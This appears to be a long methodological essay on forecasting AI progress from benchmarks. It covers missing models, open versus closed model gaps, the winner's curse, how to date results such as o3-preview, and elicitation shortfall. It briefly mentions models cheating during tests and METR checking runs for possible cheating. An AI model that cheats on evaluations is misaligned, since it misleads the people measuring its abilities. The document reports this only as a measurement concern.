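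METR's SWE-bench Verified data excluded o1 and o3, two OpenAI models that each set an ECI record on release. Leaving out a model distorts the trend in top scores only if that model would have led on the benchmark. In its study of whether maintainers would merge AI-written patches, METR chose mostly Anthropic models because they had held the top score on SWE-bench Verified for most of its history. Excluding o1 and o3 may therefore have changed the trend less than their general ability suggests.

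Epoch AI's table contains a false record, LLaMA-65B. It has the highest ECI, 109.7, of the table's earliest models, which are Meta's LLaMA models from 24 February 2023. A running maximum would start there and jump by more than 16 points when GPT-4 arrived 18 days later. But OpenAI had already released GPT-3.5 in 2022, and a version from June 2023 scored 113.0. Epoch AI instead starts its trend at GPT-4, which it judges to be the first true frontier model in the dataset. This choice applies the plausibly-best filter, though Epoch AI does not use that name.

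Gaps in coverage also follow a pattern, because testers have limited time and their own priorities. METR needs at least one to two weeks for each time-horizon evaluation and prioritizes those that help assess the risks of autonomous AI systems. To test an open-source model, it also has to find a company that will run the model correctly without storing METR's private tasks. Weaker models and models from smaller developers are probably the most likely to go untested. Leaving them out does little harm to a frontier trend, but METR can also miss a leading model.

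The ECI can help a forecaster judge which missing measurements matter. Of the three models that METR listed as unmeasured in mid-2026, Grok 4.3 had an ECI of 149.2 (for a beta version), Claude Opus 4.7 had 155.9 and GPT-5.5 had 158.7. GPT-5.4, which METR had already measured, had an ECI of 156.5, so Grok 4.3 would almost certainly not have set a record, but GPT-5.5 might have.

### Comparing open and closed models

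The fullest use of the plausibly-best filter so far comes from work on a different question, how far open models trail closed ones. Anyone can download an open model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, while a closed model is available only through its developer's service. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compared the two groups on WeirdML alone, using a running maximum for each. It found that open models had not caught up with o1 eleven months after its release.

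Ihle and colleagues (2026), in *How far behind are open models?*, extended the comparison to 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private (with tasks the public cannot see). For most benchmarks, they set a threshold at every 5% of the score. They then measured the time between the first closed model reaching each threshold and the first open model reaching it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 passed several of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, about 4.3 months later. If the same pair of models set the gap at several thresholds on one benchmark, the researchers counted that gap only once. This produced about 110 data points, which they placed at the open model's release date.

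Each data point assumes that two models were the first closed and first open models to reach a given score, so an untested model can distort it in either direction. Suppose the first tested closed model reached 60% in June and the first tested open model did so in November, so the gap appears to be five months. The real gap was eight months if an untested closed model could have reached 60% in March, or three months if an untested open model could have reached it in September.

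For every threshold, Claude Opus 4.7 therefore judged whether both models would plausibly have been first if testers had run all the relevant models. It rejected the crossing if a major missing model would probably have changed the gap significantly. Its reasons are public, along with the code and data. Ihle and colleagues then overruled some of its judgements, always to accept a point they thought Opus had been too cautious about. They describe their approach as fairly conservative in choosing benchmarks and more liberal in accepting doubtful points from them.

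In a discussion below the post, for example, a reader asked about DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had no official score on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, had measured 46%, but its setup differed from the official one. It scored Claude Opus 4.6 at 63%, compared with about 69% officially. The reply was that mixing in CAISI's scores would not be ideal. If DeepSeek V4 Pro officially scored 40%, it would cross several thresholds at once, and accepting some of them would depend on whether another open model, such as GLM-5.1, might have crossed them sooner.

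The study also includes an audit of who produced the scores:

| Source of the scores | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| One independent tester, one setup | GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME, WeirdML, SimpleBench, METR's time horizons |
| Mostly comparable, with a significant caveat | Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath, FrontierMath Tier 4, Aider Polyglot, FictionLiveBench, ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 |
| Mainly developers' reports or outside submissions | GSM8K, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, Terminal-Bench |

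Some caveats affect one side of the comparison more than the other. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems, which could raise the scores of its closed models. ARC-AGI's testers send their semi-private puzzles to the companies that run the models, so closed developers may see them. In both cases, closed models might cross a threshold too early, which would make the gap between open and closed models look too long. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, Ihle and colleagues added five open models by hand from public or self-reported scores, and every open model that was first to a threshold there is one of those five. Opus wrote the audit after a single round of web research on each benchmark, so its assessment of the sources is useful but not final.

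In May 2026, the study put open models 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Ihle and colleagues suspect that developers of open models filter benchmark tasks out of their training data less thoroughly, or train more directly for the tests. Open models had been closest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and had fallen further behind since.

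That explanation is reasonable, but the audit suggests that the difference between private and public benchmarks may also come partly from who ran the models and how. All four benchmarks with mainly self-reported or submitted scores are public. Developers tend to report results from favourable settings, which could help open models cross thresholds early. On private benchmarks, testers often run open models through outside companies that promise not to store the tasks, and faults in those companies' systems can lower the scores.

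Epoch AI answered the same question with a numerical rule instead of judging case by case. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the open model with the highest ECI and looked for the latest date on which that model would plausibly have matched the frontier. It resampled the benchmark scores many times, recalculated the ECI each time, and considered a match plausible if the open model beat the leader on that date in at least 5% of the samples.

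This gave an average gap of four months. Requiring the open model's central estimate to be higher raised the gap to six. For example, in Epoch AI's September table, Kimi K2.6, an open model released on 20 April 2026, has an ECI of 151.0. That score would have been a record until Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.1 on 18 November 2025, so under the stricter rule the gap was five months when Kimi K2.6 came out.

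The 5% rule is generous because an open model can count as level with a leader that is very probably better. Epoch AI also warns that its estimate may be too low, because open models do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers do not always release their best models. A later result on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the gap in cyber capabilities at 6 to 7 months. The estimates range from 4 to 10 months, depending on the benchmarks and what counts as catching up.

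### The winner's curse

Even if testers run every model, the top score is likely to be too high. Each score contains some luck, and the top model is more likely than the others to have had good luck. Statisticians call the resulting upward bias the winner's curse.

Suppose that ten models would each solve 80% of an unlimited supply of similar tasks. Testers run each model once on its own random set of 500. The standard error of each score is

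√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points

The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean. The top score will therefore be about 82.8%, even though no model is better than 80%. The bias grows with the number of contenders, but more and more slowly:

| Equally able models | Expected top score, in standard errors above the truth | In percentage points |
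|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.0 |

A constant bias would raise the whole trend line and leave its slope almost unchanged, but a change in the number of contenders alters the slope. Suppose the best model's true score rises from 60% to 70% in a year. If there is one contender in the first year and ten equally good ones in the second, the expected top scores are 60% and 73.2%, so the measured gain is about a third too large. With ten contenders in both years, the expected top scores are 63.4% and 73.2%, so the measured gain is 9.8 points, close to the true gain of 10.

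The number of strong contenders grew, at least at first. According to the release dates in Epoch AI's table, no model came within three ECI points of GPT-4 during the rest of 2023. In 2024, 14 models set a record or came within three points of the record. Another 16 did so in 2025, and 10 more did in 2026 by mid-August. The winner's curse has therefore probably steepened trends that start in 2023, but it should affect the slope since 2024 much less.

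The figure of 2.8 points is close to a worst case. Real contenders differ in ability, and a model that is far ahead doesn't need luck to win. They also usually face the same tasks, and Kwa and colleagues point out that this makes the errors in their time horizon estimates highly correlated between models. An unusually easy set of tasks raises every score, which shifts the trend but gives no model an advantage.

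The remaining luck includes variation between runs, which can be fairly small. If each model always solves 70% of the tasks, never solves 10%, and has an even chance on each of the other 20%, its average is still 80%, but only 100 of the 500 tasks can vary. The standard error between runs falls to 1 point, and the expected bias from ten such models falls to about 1.5 points. Repeating the runs reduces between-run error further. Epoch AI runs each model 16 times on GPQA Diamond, which cuts this error to a quarter of its single-run size.

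Leaderboards can increase the bias by accepting many entries for the same model. Entries on the full SWE-bench Verified leaderboard range from simple agents to systems that generate several solutions and review them. If twenty teams enter the same model with similar scaffolds, that model gets twenty chances at a lucky score. In the leaderboard's "bash only" view, every model uses the same minimal agent, so this view is a better starting point for estimating a trend across models.

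A record set by luck can also hide a later, real improvement. If a model with a true score of 70% happens to get 73%, a later model that gets its true score of 72% never enters the running maximum. The forecaster then sees a jump followed by a plateau. The simplest check is to run the record-holder again, because the second score wasn't selected for being high.

Filtering by plausibility does not remove the winner's curse. Ihle and colleagues say their own results contain it, since the first model to cross a threshold tends to have had a lucky score. If testers run more closed models than open ones, the closed group gets more chances to cross early, which would make the gap look longer. Ihle and colleagues suggest a more careful analysis could use the ECI to estimate the size of this effect.

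### Does the filter let forecasters choose their answer?

The main objection to the plausibly-best filter is that "plausibly" leaves too much room for choice. With five doubtful records, a forecaster can produce 32 different series by keeping or dropping each one. Even honest forecasters may find good reasons for the choices that fit their expectations, such as dropping a low recent score if they expect rapid progress or keeping it if they expect a slowdown. A running maximum leaves no such choice once the dataset is fixed.

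However, the running maximum relies on a hidden assumption that every untested model was worse than the best tested one. The LLaMA and LiveCodeBench examples show how badly this assumption can fail. The filter replaces it with judgements that other people can dispute, provided that the forecaster discloses them.

One safeguard is to set the rule before seeing how it affects the trend. For example, a forecaster could reject a record whenever an untested model from a major developer was already available and had an ECI at least three points higher. This would reject Claude 3 Haiku as the first record on LiveCodeBench, since Claude 3 Opus had an ECI nine points higher. The three-point limit is still a choice, and Epoch AI's two results for open models show that such choices matter, but the forecaster can't change it for individual records. Distance from the trend line should never be a reason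 for rejection, because removing the records that fit badly will make any trend look reliable.

Publishing the reasons for each decision also lets anyone who thinks Ihle and colleagues accepted too many doubtful crossings read the explanations, change the decisions and rerun the analysis. This matters because all their changes to Opus's judgements went in one direction. They may well have been right each time, but readers should be able to see how much the result depends on those points.

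Outside evidence such as the ECI makes a judgement less subjective, but it has limits. The ECI already includes SWE-bench Verified, so a forecaster who uses the index to check a record on that benchmark should ideally recalculate it without those scores. The best model overall is also not always the best at a particular kind of work. In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon METR had measured, but METR had not yet published a result for Gemini 3 Pro, whose ECI was 3.1 points higher. The three-point rule would therefore have rejected Opus 4.5, though many forecasters would have disagreed because Anthropic's models had so often led on coding tasks.

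In such cases the forecaster can report the trend with and without the doubtful point. Several analysts have run broader checks. Kwa and colleagues resampled their models to see how far the forecast date moved, and Epoch AI tested whether leaving out any single result changed which curve fitted best. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* removed a random 20% of METR's points a few thousand times and concluded that a line with a bend still fitted better than a straight one.

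These checks show whether a result depends on a few of the available points. They cannot show how a missing model would change the result, because every resampled dataset lacks it too. If the best early models are absent from the table, the trend may be too steep in all of the thousands of samples.

### Estimating missing scores

Another option is to estimate the missing score from the model's results on other benchmarks. The logistic formula behind the ECI gives a simple way to do this. Suppose Claude 3 Haiku, with its ECI of 117.5, scored 20% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1. The benchmark's difficulty is then 117.5 + ln(0.8/0.2)/0.1, or about 131.4. For Claude 3 Opus, at 126.5, the expected score is

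σ(0.1 × (126.5 − 131.4)) ≈ 38%

The 90% interval for Opus's ECI runs from 122.1 to 128.9, which corresponds to scores between 28% and 44%. This range is too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty about Haiku and the benchmark. It is still good evidence that Haiku was not the best model of its time, but much weaker evidence about where to put Opus on the graph, since the two ends of the range would give quite different trends.

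In February 2026, one forecaster used a more elaborate version to predict METR's time horizons for GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. Because the new models had few scores on the ECI's existing benchmarks, the forecaster added four more and recalculated capability from ten benchmarks that tested agents or difficult reasoning. The forecaster then regressed the logarithm of METR's time horizon on capability, using eight models from 2025 and giving more weight to the more capable ones. The method reproduced the known horizons of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 very well.

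The new models had only one benchmark in common, Terminal-Bench 2.0, on which Codex scored 65% and Opus 63%. The method still put Opus far ahead, largely because it scored very high on ARC-AGI-2, which the calculation treated as the hardest benchmark. The forecaster did not trust this result because developers choose which scores to publish. Anthropic had reported ARC-AGI-2 but not SWE-bench Pro, while OpenAI had done the opposite. The forecaster's own guess was about 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex.

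Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with scores on many benchmarks. Adding this model lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and raised that of SWE-bench Pro. Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus, although neither had a new score, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first, with an estimate of 11 hours. The forecaster expected the true figure to be lower because the previous Gemini model had fallen 18.5% short of its estimate.

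METR measured Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, well above the forecaster's guess, but the confidence interval was too wide to settle whether the method worked. The reversal is more informative because it shows that when two models share few benchmarks, their estimated order depends heavily on how hard the unshared ones are, and a single new model can change that order.

Estimated scores also look more certain than they are when a forecaster plots them beside measured ones. A regression places each missing model exactly where the average relationship predicts, without the scatter that real measurements have. Adding several such points makes the trend look more precise without adding any measurements. It is safer to use an estimate only to decide whether an untested model would probably have held the record, and to leave the estimate out of the fit.

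Older measurements of the same model can be a better substitute. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and used METR's earlier results for them instead. The combined series had the same doubling time as the original, 196 days, though its points fit a straight line slightly less closely. But METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 were much lower on the new tasks. If the estimates for the older models would have dropped in the same way, the combined series starts too high and understates the growth since 2019.

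## Which date a result should carry

A forecaster also has to decide where to put each result on the time axis. One score can have as many as five dates:

| Date | What happened | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | The developer finished training the model | What exists? |
| Announcement | The developer told the public about the model | What do outsiders know exists? |
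| Public release | Ordinary customers could start using the model | What can the public use? |
| Test | A tester ran the model on the benchmark | What has someone measured? |
| Leaderboard submission | The score went into a public table | What can outsiders compare? |

A forecaster predicting AI's effect on jobs would normally use release dates, since a model can't do anyone's work before people have access to it. A forecast of dangerous capabilities inside AI companies should use the date training ended. Developers often keep that date private, so forecasters usually have to use the announcement date instead. Test and submission dates suit questions such as when a regulator will have confirmed evidence of some ability.

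Release lag is the time between a model's existence or announcement and its public release. Many developers announce and release a model on the same day, in which case the only uncertain part of the lag is how long the model existed before the announcement. OpenAI released o3 117 days after announcing it, and the model changed during that time.

### The two versions of o3

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 without releasing it. According to blogger Simon Willison's live notes, only researchers who wanted to help with safety testing could get access. OpenAI released o3 to developers and most paying ChatGPT users on 16 April 2025, with Enterprise customers to follow a week later (OpenAI, 2025).

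ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, tested the December version itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the model scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private puzzles with six attempts at each. It scored 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which took about 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize later estimated that the two runs cost $26 and $4,560 per puzzle.

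When OpenAI released o3 in April, it confirmed that this was a different model from the one ARC Prize had tested. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) calls the December version "o3-preview" and lists the differences. The released model accepted images as well as text, had less computing power for each answer, and was trained further for chat and other products. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles, but said it had not trained the released model directly on ARC-AGI.

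The released model scored lower on at least three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Version announced in December 2024 | Version released in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (semi-private) | 75.7% (six attempts), 87.5% (1,024 attempts) | 41% (low effort), 53% (medium effort) |
| FrontierMath | 25.2% | about 10% |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.7% | 82% |

ARC-AGI gives the best evidence of a real difference, because the same organisation tested both versions. At medium effort, the released model returned answers to only 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Even if it had solved all seven, it would have scored only 60%. At high effort it returned 37 answers, of which 82% were correct. ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard because the puzzles the model finished first tended to be easier. The released model might have done better at high effort, but nobody could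 tell from these runs by how much.

The FrontierMath scores are harder to compare. The December figure of 25.2% comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, and the previous best was 2.0%. OpenAI ran that test itself, using its access to the questions. It had all but 50 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch AI tested the released model two days after it came out and got about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

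Epoch AI gave several possible reasons for the difference in its notes on the first version of FrontierMath. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold or more computing power, and it may have tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290. Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, added that OpenAI had announced two scores for o3, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%, and that he did not know what setup had produced the higher one. The released model's result is close to the lower December score, so most of the apparent fall may come from the setup, with little change in the model's mathematical ability.

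The two GPQA Diamond scores also come from different testers. OpenAI presented the 87.7% in December, while Epoch AI's page *o3* lists 82%. Differences in setup could easily explain a gap of under six points.

### Why the scores cannot swap dates

Moving o3's December scores to April 2025, when the public got the model, would give a forecaster a single date for o3 but may overstate what customers could get from it. It would imply that they could get 75.7% on ARC-AGI, but OpenAI had told ARC Prize that the released product did not offer the preview's level of computing power. Glazer was similarly "pretty sure" that the public had no way to reach the higher FrontierMath scores.

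Moving the April scores to December causes the opposite error. The best ARC-AGI score in December would then be 53%, although ARC Prize had already measured 75.7%. The released model may not have existed in December, since OpenAI prepared it for use in products. Dating every model by its first announcement can lead to this error, because both versions were called o3.

The two versions therefore need separate rows, each with its own scores and date. In a series of the best models known to exist, o3-preview sets the ARC-AGI record in December and the April model doesn't set one. A series of publicly available models excludes the preview, so the April model sets the record. ARC Prize called o3 at medium effort the strongest publicly available model it had tested. Epoch AI also dates o3 to April, when o3 had the highest ECI of the 107 models Epoch AI had tracked by then.

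Neither FrontierMath score belongs in a series with current results, because Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A forecaster therefore also has to record which version each score comes from.

### How release lag changes a trend

Suppose that the time horizon h of the best existing model doubles every D months:

log2(h) = t/D + c

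Here t is the month in which a model first exists, and c is a constant. If every model comes out L months later, its release date is r = t + L. Replacing t with r − L gives

log2(h) = (r − L)/D + c

A constant release lag of L months shifts the trend line L months to the right without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same, but the lag does matter when estimating what exists now. If the lag is four months and the horizon doubles every four months, the best model inside a company has twice the horizon of the best public one.

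Now suppose that the lag grows by k months each month, so that L = L₀ + k·t, where L₀ is the lag at the start. The release date is then r = L₀ + (1 + k)·t, and the trend by release date is

log2(h) = (r − L₀)/((1 + k)·D) + c

If the lag grows by k months per month, the measured doubling time is (1 + k) times the true one. For a true doubling time of 4 months, a lag that grows by one month a year (k = 1/12) gives a measured doubling time of about 4.3 months, and a lag that shrinks at the same rate gives about 3.7. These errors are modest compared with the confidence intervals on most time horizons. Over ten doublings, a difference of a third of a month adds up to just over three months.

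Mixing date rules has the same effect as a changing lag. Suppose a forecaster dates a 2023 model by its announcement and a 2025 model by its release, three months after its announcement. If the announcements were 24 months apart, the forecaster will measure 27 months between the models. They would then estimate a true doubling time of 4 months as 4.5 months, even if release lags never changed.

Release lags have probably not been constant. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its release, according to miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, only four weeks before release. (miclchen compiled these dates with the help of an AI model and checked only some of them.)

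Using these dates lengthens the doubling time calculated earlier from Lee's figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The models' release dates were 29 months apart, which gave a doubling time of 5.3 months. The first known steps towards outside testing were about 35 months apart, which gives 6.4 months. If those steps track when the models came into existence, the lag before release shrank from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which made progress look faster than it was.

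The date when outside testing began may be a poor guide to when a model first existed. OpenAI may have started recruiting testers before any of them could use GPT-4, and GPT-5 may have existed for some time before METR received it. The length of outside testing also depends on how much notice a company gives. miclchen lists about two and a half months of outside testing before the release of GPT-4o, but a week for METR's access to GPT-4.5. Models may have waited just as long inside the company even when outsiders had less time to test them. The versions that outsiders test can also differ from the released ones, so an early test date does not show that the final model already existed.

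### Limited and shelved releases

Some models have no clear public release date. Anthropic at first gave only a limited group of users access to Claude Mythos Preview. METR added an early version of it to its time-horizon graph on 8 May 2026. The graph is for "public" models, which apparently includes this one even though most people could not use it. A forecaster interested in what exists should include the result, but one interested in what ordinary customers can do would do better to wait until those customers can use this model or one at least as good.

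Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. A shelved model's release lag is not yet known, but it is at least as long as the time elapsed so far. Averaging only the lags of released models leaves out such cases and underestimates the typical lag.

The omission matters more if companies hold back models because they are unusually capable. The most advanced models would then be the most likely to be missing from a series based on release dates, and the public trend could flatten while progress inside the companies continued at the same pace. The lag would grow, as in the formula above, but possibly by much more than a month a year.

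### An allowance for internal models

Forecasters can estimate the hidden part of the lag and subtract it from the forecast date. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) did this for the AI 2027 scenario. It predicts when a leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The data came from public models, but the company would have such a system internally before releasing it.

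They put the gap between internal and public models at a median of 1.2 months, with an 80% interval from 0.25 to 6 months. They used a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the gap follows a bell curve. This makes the median the geometric mean of the two ends of the interval:

√(0.25 × 6) ≈ 1.2 months

The long upper tail raises the mean to about 2.6 months. The distribution gives roughly an 18% chance of a gap longer than o3's 117 days.

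The allowance hardly matters for their purpose. Lifland's updated version of the time-horizon forecast, from May 2025, gives a median date of February 2029 for a superhuman coder, with an 80% interval from April 2026 to 2052, so subtracting a month or two changes little. The allowance matters more for estimating a company's current internal capabilities. With Lifland and Jurkovic's median doubling time of 4.5 months, a gap of 1.2 months means that the internal horizon is about 20% longer than the public one, and a gap of six months means that it is about two and a half times as long.

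The forecasters chose this distribution by judgement in April 2025 and replaced the whole model that December. A forecast for 2026 that reuses the numbers should probably give more weight to long gaps, because GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved.

### Delays in testing and publication

Even after a release, a score can take months to appear. METR's update log shows how much the delay varies:

| Model | Release | Result added by METR | Delay |
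|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | none |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 1 day |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 13 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 days |

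Dating these results by publication would put Gemini 3 Pro more than six weeks after Opus 4.5, although Google released it six days earlier. The trend would also reflect changes in METR's workload as well as changes in the models. METR runs each system six times on every task, or about 1,000 runs. In theory these take about a day, but METR often has to restart some because of faults in the tasks or the software. People then have to check runs in which the model may have cheated.

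Early access can remove the delay. METR had preliminary results for GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, six days before its public release. METR publishes an estimate only once it is finished and the model is public. A forecaster can therefore infer little from the test date about when the model first had the ability.

Publication dates are still useful for checking old forecasts. To judge whether a forecast from 1 January 2026 was reasonable, the reader should leave out Gemini 3 Pro's time horizon, which METR had not yet published. This delay in publication also makes the most recent part of any graph provisional, since more results for those months may still come out.

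Published scores can also change. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI published a table comparing its new model GPT-6 Astra with other models. Fortune (2026) saved copies and found that one of the scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was 87.8% at 2:23 p.m., 78% by 5:17 p.m. and 83% the next day. A GPT-5.6 Sol score went from 83% to 80.5% and back. Anyone who copied the table on the first afternoon could have recorded a score that OpenAI no longer published, so forecasters should note when they copied each score and save a copy of the page.

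A leaderboard submission can also combine an old model with a new scaffold. Suppose a developer releases a model in June that scores 50%, and in December another team submits a score of 62% using the same model with a new scaffold. Dating the 62% to June would imply that people could already get that result, although the scaffold didn't exist yet. The combined system has existed only since the later of the two release dates.

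When a new scaffold raises a model's score, a forecaster tracking complete systems should date the higher score to when people could first use the scaffold. A forecaster tracking models should leave that score out or test every model with the same scaffold, because otherwise better scaffolds will look like better models. The submission date is only an estimate of the scaffold's release date, and a poor one if the team waited months to submit to the leaderboard.

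A retested model should keep its original release date in a trend of model ability, with the test date and benchmark version in separate columns. In November 2025, for example, Epoch AI let models process ten times as much text on each FrontierMath problem, because they were increasingly hitting the old limit, and reran a selection of recent strong models. Without the separate columns, a forecaster might compare a score from before the change with one from after it and count the effect of the larger limit as progress.

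### Choosing a dating rule

The simplest remedy is to use one date rule throughout. Release dates are usually the easiest to verify, and they give a sound slope if release lags stay fairly stable. The forecaster has to use the score of the version released on that date, which for o3 means ignoring the preview's score. Announcement dates are closer to when a model first existed, but they depend on marketing. A company can announce a model months before it is ready to respond to a competitor, or keep it secret until the day of release.

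Two parallel series are more informative than one. The first contains the best models known to exist, with each version dated by its first announcement or reliable test. The second contains the best publicly available models, dated by release. If the two lines stay the same distance apart, the release lag is stable and either line gives about the same doubling time. If they separate, the lag is growing, and the forecaster can choose the line that fits the question. However, few developers publish scores for both an early version and the released one. With so few pairs, the distance between the lines would depend heavily on o3.

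A forecaster can instead give each uncertain date an interval, such as August 2022 to March 2023 for GPT-4. The forecaster picks a random date from each model's interval, fits the trend, and repeats this many times to see how much the slope varies. Picking each date independently is only right if the models' lags are unrelated. If a new safety rule lengthens testing at every company, all later dates will be off in the same direction. Independent errors would mostly cancel out and make the slope look too certain, so the forecaster should also try some scenarios in which all lags grow or shrink together.

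Excluding results with long lags is the weakest of these remedies. It avoids some awkward dates, but a three-month limit would exclude o3-preview, which held the ARC-AGI record at the time. If companies delay their most capable models for safety reasons, the limit will systematically exclude frontier results. Exclusion is reasonable when nobody can tell which version a score belongs to, since neither a better date nor an interval can identify the version.

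A single series dated by release, with previews in separate rows, is enough for most forecasts of public use. Forecasting what companies have internally requires the second series or an explicit allowance like the one in AI 2027.

### Dating a gap between two groups

A forecaster who measures how far one group of models trails another has to decide which date to give the gap. In the comparison of open and closed models described earlier, the four-month gap between o1-preview in September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 could be plotted at either date. A forward-looking measure uses the September date and tracks how long others take to catch up with the leader at that time, while a backward-looking measure uses the January date and tracks how old the leader's achievement is when others match it.

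The forward-looking measure is biased low for recent months. Suppose that closed models reach one new score threshold every month, and that open models follow alternately after four months and after twelve, so the average gap is eight months. At the end of 2025, a forecaster looks at the eight thresholds that closed models reached from January to August. Open models have reached the four with four-month gaps but not the four with twelve-month gaps. The completed gaps therefore average four months, half the true figure, and the forecaster might wrongly conclude that open models are catching up.

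Dating each gap by the later model avoids this bias. During 2025, open models reach twelve thresholds, six after four months and six after twelve, so the average gap is the correct eight months. Every gap that ended in 2025 has a known length by the end of the year. Gaps still open then will enter the data when they end, without changing the figures for earlier months.

The backward-looking measure can be slow to show a growing gap. If open models stopped improving, no more gaps would close, so the series would get no new data points even as the closed models' lead grew. A forecaster can add the time since closed models first passed the oldest threshold that open models have not yet reached, which gives a minimum for that gap. The forecaster should likewise include models still awaiting release, with their waiting time so far, because leaving them out would make recent release lags look too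 short.

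## When it is uncertain how well a model was elicited

Even when a score is dated correctly, it may understate what the model could do at the time, because it also depends on the scaffold, prompts, number of attempts and computing budget. The elicitation shortfall is the gap between the score a tester got and the best score anyone could have got from the same model at that date.

A score is usually a lower bound on a model's ability, because a model that fails to repair a bug might have succeeded with a better prompt or a longer run. But a score can overstate ability when the model has seen the answers, when it cheats during the test, or when the tester reports only the luckiest of many runs. Nobody knows the best possible setup for a model, so forecasters can only estimate how far a score falls below the model's ability by comparing setups that people have tried.

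### How large the shortfall can be

On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o1 scored 34.2% with the simple scaffold that Pimpale and colleagues built and 64.6% in an entry on the public leaderboard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a similar gap, from 33% to 62.2%, which is 1.21 in log-odds, the units in which a logistic curve becomes a straight line. The line fitted earlier to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rises by about 0.17 a month, so the better scaffold raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by roughly the same amount as seven months of progress would.

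A tournament for bots that forecast world events had a similar result. In autumn 2025 the five best bots with scaffolds beat a baseline without one by 5 to 11 points per question, while the best underlying models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such analyses, estimates that good scaffolding is worth around nine months of model progress. That estimate may be somewhat high, because the top five bots probably had good luck as well as good scaffolds.

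An even larger gap appeared in September 2026, when ARC Prize tested OpenAI's newly released GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage the text a model has in view during a long task. ARC Prize published both scores for the same model on the same day, so the 37-point difference comes entirely from the setup. A forecaster who plotted earlier models' Standard scores and then added Astra's 99.9% would count all 37 points as progress.

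The choice of harness also affects how long ARC-AGI-3 stays useful as a benchmark. Scores with the Standard harness can still rise, but scores with the other harness are already saturated.

Developers tend to publish scores from the favourable end of the range. OpenAI's announcement of Astra said "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", where effort means how much reasoning the model does before it answers. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the scores for rival companies' models usually came from published leaderboards. One table could therefore compare Astra at its best setting with rivals at settings chosen by others. Taking the highest score across several settings also inflates the result slightly, through the winner's curse described earlier.

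A model's best setting may not be available to customers. On its version of ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 5.5% and then changed it to 11.5%. OpenAI told Forlini that it might change the score back, because the higher one came from a level of reasoning that customers could not buy. The better estimate is 11.5% for what the model can do and 5.5% for what the public can do with it.

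### How a changing shortfall distorts a trend

Let c(t) be the best score that anyone could get from the leading model at time t, and u(t) the elicitation shortfall. The observed score is

s(t) = c(t) − u(t)

and its slope is

ds/dt = dc/dt − du/dt

The slope of the observed scores equals the rate at which capability grows plus the rate at which the shortfall shrinks. A constant shortfall lowers the whole line without changing its slope. If capability rises by 12 points a year and the shortfall shrinks by 5 points a year, the observed scores rise by 17 points a year.

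A shortfall that changes partway through a series can create an acceleration or hide one, as in these two invented cases:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Steady progress** | | | |
| Best possible score | 40% | 52% | 64% |
| Shortfall | 10 points | 10 points | 2 points |
| Observed score | 30% | 42% | 62% |
| **Accelerating progress** | | | |
| Best possible score | 40% | 48% | 64% |
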